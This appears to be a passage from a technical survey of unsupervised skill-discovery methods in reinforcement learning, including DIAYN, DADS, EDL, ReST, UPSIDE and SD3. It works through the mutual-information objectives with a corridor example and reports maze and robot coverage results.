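DIAYN's action-entropy term does give a small reason to want more space. Eysenbach and colleagues work this out for two skills on an N × N grid where the agent can move up, down, left or right. Each skill takes half the grid and visits its cells evenly. Away from the border between the halves, a skill can choose all four moves equally often, which gives an action entropy of log 4 = 1.39 nats. In a cell next to the border, it must avoid stepping into the other skill's half, and they count the entropy there as three-quarters of log 4. Border cells make up a fraction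 2/N of each half, so the average is:

H(A | S, Z) = log 4 · (1 − 1/(2N))

This is 1.30 nats at N = 8 and 1.34 at N = 16. After the weight of 0.1, quadrupling the number of cells adds only about 0.004 nats to the objective, and going from N = 16 to an infinitely large grid adds about the same amount. The figure of 1.04 for border cells is approximate. A skill that chose evenly among its three remaining moves there would have an entropy of log 3 = 1.10, which gives nearly the same gain.

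The effect in the corridor is similar. Ten skills have 18 border cells whether each skill covers five cells (50 in total) or ten (100 in total). The longer blocks leave more room for random steps, but after weighting, the door is worth less than 0.01 nats, compared with 0.69 nats under state entropy.

The bonus has more influence on how skills divide up the space available to them. Each border cell reduces action entropy somewhat, so DIAYN's objective favors divisions with short borders. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that borders therefore tend to fall at bottlenecks. In a building with two rooms joined by a doorway, two skills would score highest by covering one room each, provided the agent can already reach both.

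### Paying the agent to stay alive

The term −log p(z) in DIAYN's reward is a constant when the distribution over labels is fixed. If all episodes have the same length, it can be removed safely because it adds the same amount to each one. But in many simulated worlds an episode can end early, for example when a hopping robot falls over, and the constant then rewards the agent for each extra step.

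Suppose there are ten labels and the discriminator gives the true one a probability of 0.5. With the constant, the agent earns 1.61 per step, so without discounting it collects about 1,609 over 1,000 steps but only 16 if it falls after ten. Without the constant, it gets log 0.5 = −0.69 per step, or −693 over 1,000 steps and −7 over ten, so it would do best to fall as soon as possible.

Eysenbach and colleagues keep the constant for this reason, but note that designers can remove it in environments such as the car in the valley, where ending the episode quickly is desirable. They also justify the constant with a hypothetical case in which episodes never end and every skill eventually breaks the robot's sensors in the same way. After that, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so the agent gets log(1/N) at every step forever. Adding log N to each step of a finite episode is equivalent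 to pretending that the sensors break this way once the episode ends.

Their argument that the reward never goes negative assumes that the discriminator always does better than chance. If it assigns the true skill label a probability of 5%, the reward is −0.69 even with the constant. A skill that enters states the discriminator associates with another skill can therefore still have an incentive to end the episode, at least until the discriminator or the policy adjusts.

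The constant rewards survival, not reach. An agent that holds a recognisable pose for the whole episode earns 2.30 per step, the same as one that walks a long way. The constant can even discourage expansion. Suppose passing through the corridor's door carried a 1% risk of ending the episode. A skill that went through at step 50 of 1,000 would lose about 0.01 × 950 × 2.30 = 22 nats of expected reward and gain no extra reward for going through.

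### DADS and predictable transitions

DIAYN allows a skill to wander at random inside its own territory. This is a problem if another program is supposed to plan with the skills, because it needs to know what each one will do. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, therefore maximise the mutual information between the label and the next state s′, given the current state s:

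I(s′; z | s) = H(s′ | s) − H(s′ | s, z)

The first term rewards variety in what the skills do from the same state, and the second rewards each skill for being predictable. DADS trains a model q(s′ | s, z), called the skill dynamics, that predicts the next state from the current state and the label. The reward compares its prediction under the true label with the average over L labels drawn at random:

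r = log q(s′ | s, z) − log [ average of q(s′ | s, zᵢ) over the L labels ]

Training alternates between fitting the skill-dynamics model to recent transitions and improving the policy on the reward. For the four-legged Ant, each round collects 2,000 steps, or about ten episodes, each with one label. The program then takes 32 gradient steps on the skill-dynamics model and 128 on the policy.

Suppose three skills in the middle of the corridor step left, stay and step right. The model predicts each outcome with certainty under its own label and gives it zero probability under the other two labels, so each skill gets a DADS reward of log 3 ≈ 1.10. If the skills instead moved at random within separate blocks, DIAYN would give them its maximum reward, but DADS would give them zero reward if its model predicted the same random step under every label.

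Unlike DIAYN's reward, the DADS reward can overstate the mutual information. Replacing p(s′ | s, z) with a model gives a lower bound, but DADS must also estimate p(s′ | s), and Sharma and colleagues show that any error in that estimate pushes the result upward. They estimate this term by treating all labels as equally likely in every state, which is reasonable for walking, where the skills should work from anywhere. Drawing a new label at every step would make the estimate more accurate, but in their tests it badly slowed learning and the skills were no longer useful or interpretable.

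DADS can also use continuous labels, such as a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, with L = 500 for the comparison. The ceiling of log N then no longer applies, because there is no fixed number of skills N, but the number of outcomes the agent can produce in one step still limits the mutual information. In the corridor, the agent has at most three possible next cells, so the mutual information is at most log 3 = 1.10 nats, however many labels there are and whichever side of the door the agent is on.

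Sharma and colleagues usually hide the robot's x and y position from both the policy and the skill-dynamics model, but the model still predicts how the position will change. In their main Ant tests, it predicts only that change. A skill that waves a leg without moving the body then looks the same as one that stands still, so skills have to travel in different ways to be told apart. A designer can similarly show DIAYN's discriminator only the robot's centre of mass. But unlike a DADS skill, which has to keep moving, a DIAYN skill can then be recognised while holding one position.

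This version of DADS gives the corridor agent some incentive to pass the door, even with a fixed number of skills, because the designer chose to measure movement instead of position. If the agent can't see its cell number, then once it reaches a wall, a skill that always steps right can't be told apart from one that stands still. With the door shut, the agent reaches the wall at cell 50, and after that neither skill produces any movement. If it can get through the door, the two skills stay distinguishable for another 50 steps.

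## Working out the best possible skill set

With ten labels, the skill-discovery reward can't exceed log 10, and the corridor agent can earn that without opening the door. A designer could reply that ten labels are too few. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) works out the best possible skill set with unlimited labels, for worlds with finitely many states and actions. It treats every possible policy as a candidate skill, as though each had its own network. Learning then consists only of giving each candidate a probability, and the learned skills are the few whose probability is above zero. The probabilities can change, as in VIC, whereas DIAYN keeps them fixed.

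### Policies as points

In a three-state world, a policy's state distribution is three numbers that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. A policy that spends all its time in one state is at a corner, and one that divides its time evenly is in the middle. The corridor needs 99 dimensions instead of two, but the same reasoning applies.

The dynamics of the world put some points out of reach. If the agent can reach two points, it can reach every point on the line between them by choosing at random, at the start of each episode, between the policies that reach those two points. The reachable points therefore form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state.

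The corridor has 3¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, but only 100 corners. A deterministic agent starting from cell 1 eventually either stays in one cell or steps back and forth between two neighbours. Stepping between cells 7 and 8 gives the same state distribution as a blend of standing in 7 and standing in 8, so it isn't a corner. That leaves one corner for each cell the agent can walk to and stay in, so there are only 50 when the door is shut.

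Suppose a downstream task gives a reward r(s) in each state. The agent's average reward is Σ d(s) r(s), a weighted sum of the coordinates of its point, and a weighted sum is always largest at some corner of a polytope. Every corner is also the best policy for some reward. A skill set that contained every corner would therefore include an optimal policy for every task whose reward depends only on the state. Eysenbach and colleagues call the search for the smallest such set the vertex discovery problem.

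### Corners at equal distance

One can also write mutual information as an average distance:

I(S; Z) = average over skills of KL( d(s | z) ‖ d(s) )

Here d(s | z) is the state distribution of one skill, and d(s) is the average over all skills. The KL divergence is larger when a skill's distribution differs more from the average.

The best skills are all at corners. Any other skill is a blend of corner skills, and replacing it with those skills, in the same proportions, raises the score. The overall distribution does not change, so H(S) stays the same, but the new skills are on average less spread out than the blend, so H(S | Z) falls. In the corridor, a skill that paces over a stretch of cells is such a blend. If labels are unlimited, the best skill set there consists entirely of skills that walk to a cell and stop.

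At the optimum, every skill in use is also equally far from the average, and no unused policy is farther away. If one were, moving some probability to it would raise the mutual information. In the earlier example, eight of the ten skills visit the same states. With equal probabilities, the two distinct skills are 2.30 nats from the average and the eight duplicates only 0.22. At the best probabilities, all ten are log 3 = 1.10 nats away.

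The average of the best skill set is also the point that minimizes the distance to the farthest policy. Eysenbach and colleagues compare this to choosing a site for a facility so that the most distant customer's trip is as short as possible. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Task Adaptation from Skills* that only one average satisfies this condition.

### How many distinct skills survive

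Equal distance limits the number of skills. With |S| states, the average has |S| − 1 free coordinates, because all its coordinates must add up to one. The common distance is one more unknown, for a total of |S|. Each skill in use adds one equation, which sets its distance from the average equal to the common distance. More than |S| equations usually have no solution, so the best set has at most |S| distinct skills.

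The argument needs the regularity condition that no extra corners lie at exactly the same distance. Yang and colleagues drop this condition, so more than |S| corners can be optimal at once. The extra corners don't raise the maximum, because some set of at most |S| optimal corners always produces the same average.

With |S| states and |A| actions, the best set has at most |S| distinct skills, but the polytope can have up to |A|^|S| corners. For ten states and four actions, that is at most ten skills and up to 1,048,576 corners. Longer or continuous labels don't help, since the extra labels only duplicate skills already in the set. Counting actions as part of the state raises the limit to |S| · |A| skills, but in a three-state example by Eysenbach and colleagues, this version still found three of the six corners.

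The best set can even be smaller than |S|. Eysenbach and colleagues show a three-state world where only two skills survive. One can see how this happens by taking two corners from an example by Yang and colleagues and adding a third:

| Corner | State distribution | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.253 |
| B | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.253 |
| C | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.105 |

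The best set uses A and B half the time each, so the average is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and the mutual information is 0.253 nats. C is too close to that average to be worth including, and using all three equally often would lower the mutual information to 0.19 nats. But C is the best policy for a task that rewards being in the first state, where it earns 0.4 per step and the learned skills, A and B, each earn 0.2.

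Fixing the label probabilities, as DIAYN does, can cause a different loss by making some skills identical. In the full example by Yang and colleagues, four corners, including A and B, are equally far from the average. With four equally likely labels, reaching the maximum requires putting two labels at A and two at B, which leaves the other two corners unused.

### The corridor with a skill for every cell

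The corridor is an easy case because it has as many corners as cells. Ignoring the walk from cell 1 for now, suppose each reachable cell has one skill that stays there. Skills and cells then match one to one, so H(S | Z) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S), which is log 50 = 3.91 nats with the door shut and log 100 = 4.61 nats with it open. Opening the door adds 0.69 nats, the same as under state entropy.

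So the exact objective does reward reach, up to the point where the number of labels becomes the limit:

| Labels available | Maximum, door shut | Maximum, door open | Value of the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 50 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 0 |
| 60 | 3.91 | 4.09 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 3.91 | 4.61 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.91 | 4.61 | 0.69 |

These figures assume the program can also choose how often to use each label. A robot has so many states that the labels will almost always run out before the states do.

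The exact objective also rewards a skill for being the first to reach a state. If 50 skills stand in cells 1 to 50, one per cell, their average gives cell 51 a probability of zero, so a policy that stands there is infinitely far from the average. Choosing that policy even 1% of the time raises the mutual information by 0.017 nats. But this calculation uses the true probability of each label given the state. A discriminator that has never seen cell 51 can only guess the label there, so training can miss the optimum.

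The walk from cell 1 also affects the maximum, because the skills' paths overlap. If we count the walk and choose the best label probabilities, the maximum for 1,000-step episodes is 3.72 nats with the door shut and 4.23 with it open, so opening the door adds 0.51 nats.

Eysenbach and colleagues use the discounted state distribution, which gives the walk more weight. At γ = 0.99, a skill that goes to cell 80 spends 55% of its discounted visits on the way. The maximum is then 2.84 nats with the door shut and 2.90 with it open, so opening the door adds only 0.06 nats, even with unlimited labels. It still adds the full 0.69 nats to state entropy at the same discount, because state entropy doesn't penalise skills for sharing a path. How strongly a skill-discovery reward pushes outwards therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the number of labels.

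### The average as a starting point

When the set of achievable state distributions has more than |S| corners, no set of at most |S| skills can be optimal for every task, so the best learned skill will sometimes be suboptimal. But Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the skills' average state distribution is the best starting point when an adversary will choose the task.

They measure the cost of a task as the reward the agent still misses after adapting, plus the distance it had to move. If d₀ is the starting distribution and d the distribution after adapting:

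cost = (best achievable reward − reward under d) + KL( d ‖ d₀ )

The proof has three steps:

1. For a given start and reward, the best compromise is to make each state's probability proportional to d₀(s) · e^r(s). The cost is then the best achievable reward minus log Σ d₀(s) e^r(s).
2. The adversary picks a target policy d⁺ and the worst reward for which it is optimal, r(s) = log d⁺(s) − log d₀(s), plus any constant. This makes the cost KL( d⁺ ‖ d₀ ), the distance from the start to the target.
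3. The adversary's best target is the policy farthest from d₀, so the designer should put d₀ where the farthest policy is as near as possible. That point is the average of the best skill set, and the worst-case cost there equals the maximum mutual information.

In the corridor, the best start covers all 100 cells evenly. If we again ignore the walk, a task that gives a reward of 1 per step in cell 80 and nothing elsewhere has a cost of 0.98. With a reward of 5 the cost is 4.09, and it never exceeds 4.61 however large the reward. If the agent instead starts with no visits beyond cell 50, its cost equals the reward and has no upper limit. Covering the cells past the door therefore limits the cost of tasks there.

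However, a higher maximum doesn't mean that the agent is better prepared. Opening the door raises the smallest possible worst-case cost from 3.91 to 4.61, because the adversary then has more tasks to choose from.

Using the average as a starting policy is easy, since the agent only has to draw a skill at random for each episode. The adaptation step is much less realistic. Eysenbach and colleagues show that it amounts to one exact step of natural gradient descent, a method that measures an update's size by how much it changes a distribution, here the distribution over states. To take that step, an agent would need to know how every change to its policy affects which states it visits, and finding that out would probably mean exploring the world again. Their model also leaves out how the agent collects data and updates its network. They call the procedure "somewhat unrealistic and idealized."

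In practice, skills also share one network, which may be unable to produce some of the state distributions in the polytope. Yang and colleagues add that most practical methods adapt from one of the learned skills instead of from the average, so the theorem gives little insight into why those methods work.

### Starting from a skill, and measuring distance

Yang and colleagues analyse adaptation that starts from the learned skill closest to the task's best policy. They show that two skill sets with the same maximum mutual information can differ in how well they prepare an agent, for instance when two skills in one set nearly coincide. To distinguish such sets, they compute, for each skill, the mutual information between the state and whether that skill is active, and take the lowest value. Under some assumptions, including that the state space is large and that the best policies for new tasks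 lie far from the skills' average, a higher minimum lowers an upper bound on the worst-case adaptation cost, though the cost itself need not fall.

KL divergence is an awkward measure of how far a skill is from a task. If the task is to stand in cell 80, a skill that stands in cell 79 and one that stands in cell 1 are both infinitely far away. Yang and colleagues therefore also study the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability that has to move by the distance it has to move. By this measure, the skill in cell 79 is 1 step from the task and the skill in cell 1 is 79 steps away.

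Maximising the sum of Wasserstein distances between skills rewards opening the door even with two labels. The two skills go to opposite ends of the reachable cells, so opening the door increases the distance between them from 49 steps to 99. With ten labels, however, the best arrangement puts five skills at each end and none in between.

Their second algorithm, PWSEP, avoids the duplicates by adding one skill at a time, as far as possible from every blend of the earlier ones. If the first two skills occupy cells 1 and 100, the third goes to the middle. Yang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every corner in one round per corner, which solves the vertex discovery problem in theory. In practice, there can be exponentially many corners, and the proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum in every round.

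Another analysis suggests that the usual reward for mutual information can discourage movement. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, study methods that learn a representation φ of each state and guess the label from the change in φ over one step. With labels that are random directions z, the reward splits into two parts:

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z − log [ average over labels z′ of e^((φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z′) ]

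The first part grows when the agent moves in the direction of its label. The second part subtracts an amount that grows roughly with the square of the movement, whatever the direction. METRA, a method that rewards distance, omits the second part when training the policy, and Zheng and colleagues find that this increases the agent's coverage of the state space. Some of the improvement in coverage therefore comes from departing from mutual information.

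Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method, Contrastive Successor Features, on this analysis. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method's learned features can match the true state up to a linear transformation. The proof assumes that, across all skills, the agent already moves equally often in every direction, so it leaves open whether the reward makes the agent spread out.

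In their experiments on the Ant robot, state coverage was lower with a small, fixed set of labels than with new labels drawn throughout training, and the learned features matched the true state less well. Labels are directions in this method, so the corridor's ceiling doesn't apply directly, but having too few labels still limited how far the agent spread.

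## Checking what training finds

With ten labels, the best possible skill set fits easily on the near side of the corridor's door. Training might still send an agent through the door, or it might produce an agent that doesn't use all the space it could easily have used. Researchers check by training the skills, then running each one and recording where the agent goes.

### What DIAYN's skills did

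Eysenbach and colleagues first trained a point that starts each episode in the middle of a square box and can move in any direction. It learned six skills, which moved out from the centre and away from each other. They then trained three simulated robots. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, flip, and fall over. The hopper, which has a single leg, learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged ant, which can move anywhere on a flat surface, learned to jump, rotate in place, flip onto its back and walk along many kinds of curve, but not to walk in a straight line.

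So only some of the skills that the reward produced make the robot travel. Eysenbach and colleagues scored each skill on the robot's usual benchmark reward, which the agent had never received in training, and compared it with untrained skills. Hopper skills that hopped or stood for the whole episode scored at least 1,000, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for standard algorithms trained on the task itself. Other hopper skills fell over at once and scored below 100. Untrained half-cheetah skills mostly scored near zero. The trained ones rarely did, because each had to move somehow to be recognisable. Running in place, flopping on the nose and doing backflips all scored about −100.

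The ant's result looks worse than it is. Its benchmark rewards running in one fixed direction, penalises effort and adds a bonus for staying alive, so an untrained ant that does nothing scores close to 1,000. No DIAYN skill beat that, since a curved walk takes effort and makes little progress in the chosen direction. When Eysenbach and colleagues scored the skills on distance from the starting point instead, some did well, beating a single policy trained with VIME, an exploration bonus. But this comparison covers only the best skills in the set and is weak evidence about the typical one.

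The weight on random actions also affected how far skills went. In a test with a point moving in a box, a small weight produced skills that covered long distances in different directions but missed large parts of the box. A larger weight made the skills visit more varied states, but a still larger one made them hard to tell apart.

### Showing the discriminator only the body's position

The ant's state has 111 numbers, so a skill can be recognisable in many ways that don't require the ant to travel. In one experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues removed most of these ways by showing the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass.

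The ant had to visit the corners of a four-metre square in a set order, earning one point for each, while a second policy chose a new skill every 100 steps. The centre-of-mass skills did better than the ordinary DIAYN skills. Eysenbach and colleagues present the use of centre of mass as a way to supply prior knowledge, which is fair, because the designer has decided in advance that location matters.

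The restriction makes skills move, but not far. Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2022), in *Direct then Diffuse*, also trained DIAYN on the ant with a discriminator that saw only its x and y coordinates. It learned 20 distinguishable skills by taking a few steps and then hovering, and all of them stayed close to the start. On the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker, where the discriminator saw only x, the robots learned to fall on their backs. As in the corridor, twenty skills can earn the maximum reward by standing in twenty neighbouring places.

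### Why discovery stalls near the start

A skill set that stays near the start can be optimal, and a state that no skill has visited earns nothing when the discriminator can only guess the label. Campos and colleagues derive the same zero for the forward form. They assume N equally likely skills and perfect estimates of how often each skill has visited each state so far, written ρ(s | z). The reward is then:

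r = log N − log ( 1 + sum over the other skills z′ of ρ(s | z′) / ρ(s | z) )

The sum compares the other skills' visits to the state with those of the active skill. This gives three cases:

1. If only the active skill visits the state, every ratio is zero and the reward is log N.
2. If m skills visit it equally often, the sum is m − 1 and the reward is log N − log m.
3. If no skill has ever visited it, every ratio is zero divided by zero. Adding the same tiny number to every frequency turns each ratio into 1. The sum is then N − 1, and the reward is log N − log N = 0.

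With ten skills, a state that two skills share gives a reward of 1.61 instead of 2.30. A newly discovered state gives the same low reward as one that every other skill already visits.

The reward past the door stays at zero only until the discriminator has trained on the new visits. It can then assign the state to the skill that found it, and the reward there rises to 2.30. But the skill was already getting 2.30 per step where it was, so if it spends 50 steps past the door in an early episode, it loses 50 × 2.30 = 115 nats and, at best, later returns to its old level.

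The size of this loss depends on when the discovery happens. Early in training the skills overlap and earn little reward anywhere, so the agent loses almost nothing by entering an unfamiliar state. As the skills become distinct, familiar states yield more reward and the agent loses more by leaving them. An agent that hasn't found the door by then is therefore less likely to find it afterwards, unless something else makes it explore.

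### What happened in a maze

Campos and colleagues tested this in a continuous 10 × 10 maze with narrow passages between its rooms. The agent knew its position but could not see the walls. It could move up to 0.95 in each coordinate per step, and each episode lasted 50 steps. They compared two methods, one for each form of the mutual information. One was essentially DIAYN without its bonus for random actions, and the other was a version of DADS that doesn't plan with its model.

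With both methods, most skills ended up in different parts of the starting room. Campos and colleagues also plotted where a policy with random weights went, and the trained skills did not go beyond that area. Training had divided the region the agent could already reach by chance among the skills.

The skills an agent learned also depended on the arbitrary choice of starting point. In a corridor 12 units long, an agent that began in the centre learned completely different skills from one that began near the left end, although both could reach the same places.

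These results are plots of trajectories, but Kamienny and colleagues later measured coverage in a larger version of the maze, 50 units on each side. They divided it into 100 regions and counted how many the agent reached after up to ten million training steps. A policy that picked actions at random reached 29. DIAYN reached fewer with ten skills (18) and twenty skills (23), and about the same number with fifty (30).

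In the corridor, for example, an agent that steps left, steps right or stays with equal probability visits about 30 cells on average in a 1,000-step episode. Ten skills that stop in cells 1 to 10 visit only ten cells in total, yet they get nearly the maximum reward.

### Exploring first and learning skills afterwards

Campos and colleagues propose a method called Explore, Discover and Learn, or EDL, which splits the work into three stages:

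1. Collect a set of states that the skills should cover, ideally spread evenly over everywhere the agent can go.
2. Train an autoencoder on those states. This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses each state into one of N codes while the other reconstructs a typical state from each code. The codes become the skill labels.
3. Train the policy so that each label takes the agent to the states that the second network associates with it. The reward is log q(s | z), where q is that network's estimate.

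The agent's behaviour no longer determines which states count, and the reward stays fixed during the last stage. Suppose the first stage supplies states from all 100 cells of the corridor. Ten codes then settle near the middles of ten equal blocks, at about cells 5, 15 and so on up to 95. The skill for cell 95 gets a higher reward the closer it comes to that cell, so the reward encourages it to open the door. If the first stage supplied only cells 1 to 50, the codes would settle between cells 3 and 48, and no skill would get a higher reward for going past cell 50.

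EDL therefore moves the problem of finding the door into its first stage. In a 5 × 5 maze, Campos and colleagues ran that stage with the state-coverage method of Lee and colleagues, which rewards visiting states evenly. EDL's skills spread over the whole maze, while the two older methods never reached its right side. In the maze with narrow passages, the same exploration method failed, so Campos and colleagues had to test the other two stages with an oracle, a program that supplies valid states from anywhere in the maze.

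Even then, the last stage had trouble. Knowing which states exist is a big advantage, but the agent still has to learn a route to them. Its reward is based on distance that ignores walls, so it can get stuck against the wall nearest to its goal. Campos and colleagues needed an extra training technique, Sibling Rivalry, to get it unstuck. In the larger maze of Kamienny and colleagues, EDL with fifty skills reached 33 of the 100 regions, only four more than random actions, even though an oracle had given it states from everywhere in the maze. In a U-shaped maze without the bottleneck, it reached 52, compared with 23 for random actions.

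### Rewarding disagreement between discriminators

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues proposed DISDAIN, a method meant to offset the penalty for new states directly. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) groups it with other methods that add an exploration reward to skill discovery. DISDAIN trains several discriminators on the same data from different random starting weights. Their predictions agree in familiar states, where they have all learned the same answer, and differ in new states, where they have not yet learned one. The bonus is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

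Suppose ten discriminators are given cell 51 for the first time and each assigns 100% to a different label. Their average gives every label 10%, which has an entropy of 2.30 nats, while each individual prediction has an entropy of zero. The bonus is the difference, 2.30, which equals the reward the skill lost by leaving its own territory. If all ten instead gave every label 10%, their predictions would agree and the bonus would be zero. The method therefore relies on networks making confident, conflicting predictions where they have no data.

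Once the discriminators have trained on cell 51, they agree and the bonus disappears, leaving only the ordinary reward, which is at most log N. The bonus reduces the reward the agent loses by exploring past the door, but it doesn't keep rewarding a skill for staying there. If there are more labels than the near side can keep distinct, the ordinary reward favors staying there, and the bonus helps the agent find the space.

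### Training skills one at a time

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery via Recurrent Skill Training* (Jiang, Gao and Chen, 2022) argues that lack of exploration is only part of the trouble. In a maze of two rooms joined by a narrow opening, two of DIAYN's skills got through the opening during training, but by the end none did. Jiang and colleagues call this exploration degradation.

Their explanation uses a grid of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, with the start in cell 0 diagonally opposite cell 3. Skill 1 happens to visit cells 0, 2 and 3, and skill 2 visits cells 0, 1 and 3. Both have reached cell 3, so the discriminator gives each label 50% there, and the reward is log 0.5 + log 2 = 0. Only one skill has visited each of cells 1 and 2, so the reward for that skill there is log 2 = 0.69. Skill 1 therefore learns to stop in cell 2 and skill 2 in cell 1. Neither goes to cell 3 any more, although either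 could have earned 0.69 there if the other had stayed away.

A bottleneck makes this worse, because every skill that gets through has to use the same opening. The skills share the states around it, so they earn a low reward there.

Recurrent Skill Training (ReST) trains the skills in turn and gives each its own policy network. Each skill also has a pair of networks that track which states it has visited. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on the states the skill visits, so the prediction error is low in those states and high elsewhere. A skill's reward is high in states where the error is high for every other skill. In the four-cell example, skill 1 trains first and settles in cell 2. When skill 2 trains, no other skill visits cell 3, so skill 2 keeps its route through cells 1 and 3, and the two skills together cover the grid.

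Jiang and colleagues trained ten skills in each of four mazes, with three random seeds. ReST covered clearly more of each maze than DIAYN or DADS, with about the same mutual information between skills and locations. Giving DIAYN and DADS a separate network for each skill made little difference, so ReST's gain did not come from the extra networks alone. On the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, ReST learned skills that travelled, while the older methods mostly learned to hold poses.

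ReST's reward isn't capped at log N, but it isn't obvious that it rewards reach. If the error were zero where another skill had been and constant everywhere else, a skill alone in cell 7 would score the same as a skill alone in cell 80. The errors of real networks tend to grow as states become less like the training data, which probably explains some of the extra travel. ReST also needs more experience because it trains one skill at a time. Jiang and colleagues have no version of it for continuous labels.

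### Going somewhere and then spreading out

Kamienny and colleagues designed their method, UPSIDE, to address the limited range of a single episode. An agent that returns to its starting point after every skill can't get further than one skill takes it. Longer skills are harder to train, so UPSIDE chains short ones.

Each UPSIDE policy has a directed part, which takes the agent towards a particular region, and a diffusing part, which then moves it at random around the place it reached. The discriminator receives only states from the diffusing part, so the directed part is rewarded for taking the agent to a region where the random movements are still recognisable. Each part lasts 10 steps in the mazes and 50 on the robots.

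The number of skills can change as well. Starting from an existing endpoint, the program does the following:

1. It trains a few new policies from that endpoint.
2. If the discriminator gives the true label a probability of at least 80% on average for every new policy, the program adds another one and trains again.
3. If some policy falls short, the program removes the least recognisable one and trains again.
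4. The policies that remain become new endpoints from which the program can grow further ones.

The result is a tree of skills. To reach a distant endpoint, the agent runs the directed parts along the branch that leads there.

In the corridor, the directed part of a skill covers at most ten cells, so the first layer of the tree ends at cell 11 or earlier and five layers can reach cell 51. Opening the door also has a value in UPSIDE that it lacks in DIAYN with ten skills, because the number of skills, N, is not fixed. UPSIDE is designed to learn as many recognisable skills as possible, and each needs several cells to itself because its diffusing part wanders. The number that fit is roughly proportional to the corridor's length, so opening the door about doubles N and raises the log N ceiling by about 0.69 nats.

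Here are the numbers of regions reached, out of 100, in the two large mazes:

| Method | Maze with bottleneck | U-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 29 | 23 |
| DIAYN, 50 skills | 30 | 25 |
| DIAYN with skills chained in a tree | 38 | 50 |
| EDL, 50 skills, with an oracle | 33 | 52 |
| UPSIDE without the tree, 50 skills | 51 | 57 |
| UPSIDE | 86 | 71 |

In the table, the directed and diffusing parts alone raise coverage of the bottleneck maze from 30 to 51, and chaining raises it to 86. Chaining DIAYN's skills helps much less, because chaining requires skills that reliably end in one place. UPSIDE also learns more than fifty policies if it finds room for them, so the last row doesn't compare equal numbers of skills.

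UPSIDE also spread further than DIAYN on the ant, the half-cheetah and the walker. The half-cheetah's skills are less impressive than the counts suggest, since it still fell on its back and then learned to move forwards and backwards in that position. UPSIDE needs the designer to choose a good description of the state, which was position alone for these robots, and the agent must be able to return to the start for every episode.

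### Coverage against distinctness

Two more recent studies show what happens when designers adjust the balance between spreading out and staying recognisable. Xiao and colleagues reward each skill for visiting states that the others rarely visit. Their method is called SD3, and with n equally likely skills its reward is:

r = log n + log [ λ d(s | z) / ( λ d(s | z) + sum over the other skills of d(s | z′) ) ]

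Here d(s | z), which an autoencoder estimates, is how often skill z visits state s, and the designer chooses the weight λ. At λ = 1, the average of this reward is exactly the mutual information. A larger λ reduces the penalty for overlap. With ten skills, the reward for a state that two skills share equally is 1.61 at λ = 1 and 1.90 at λ = 2. For a state that all ten share equally, it is 0 at λ = 1 and 0.60 at λ = 2. This weakens the effect that made Jiang and colleagues' two skills abandon a cell.

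But the maximum is still log n for any λ, and skills reach it whenever they don't overlap. Xiao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, each skill could visit a single state of its own. They therefore add a second reward for states that are new to the particular skill. In a world with a finite number of states |S|, it is approximately:

bonus = (|S| / 2) / (number of times this skill has visited the state + a small constant)

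In the corridor, a cell that a skill has visited ten times would have a bonus of about 5, and a cell it has visited 1,000 times would have a bonus of 0.05. The total reward includes this bonus multiplied by a weight α. Each skill has its own visit counts, so the same cell can have a large bonus for one skill and a small one for another. The bonus expands the skills until they overlap, and the other reward then separates them again.

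In one experiment, agents learned ten skills in a maze over 250,000 steps. DIAYN and DADS produced trajectories that were easy to tell apart but did not reach the far corner. CIC, which mainly maximises the entropy of the agent's movements, covered the whole maze, but its skills were hard to tell apart. SD3's skills reached the farthest point and remained distinguishable.

The result depended on α. At 0 and 0.02, the skills were distinct but did not fully explore the maze. At 0.08 they explored it, but different runs of the same skill ended in scattered places. Xiao and colleagues settled on 0.04. The distinctness reward alone again left part of the maze unvisited, so most of SD3's extra reach comes from the exploration bonus.

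In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) changed the discriminator's input. They trained 100 skills in simulation for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. They ran each skill for 20 seconds, divided each dimension of velocity, rotation and tilt into 50 bins, and measured the share of bins that the skills reached.

| What the discriminator sees | Bins reached |
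|---|---|
| Velocity and rotation | 42.9% |
| Velocity, rotation and tilt | 49.6% |
| All of these plus joint positions and speeds | 22.2% |
| Three discriminators, one each for velocity and rotation, tilt, and joints | 58.7% |

The single discriminator with the most information led to the lowest coverage. Its reward rose fastest, yet most of its skills stood still in different poses. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the reward rises without the variety the designers wanted. With 100 skills, the maximum reward is log 100 ≈ 4.61, and 100 different poses are enough to reach it.

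Averaging the rewards of three discriminators narrows this loophole. If all 100 poses are upright and motionless, the joint discriminator still gives 4.61, but the other two can't tell the skills apart and give 0, for an average of 1.54. The skills must also differ in speed and tilt to earn the rest.

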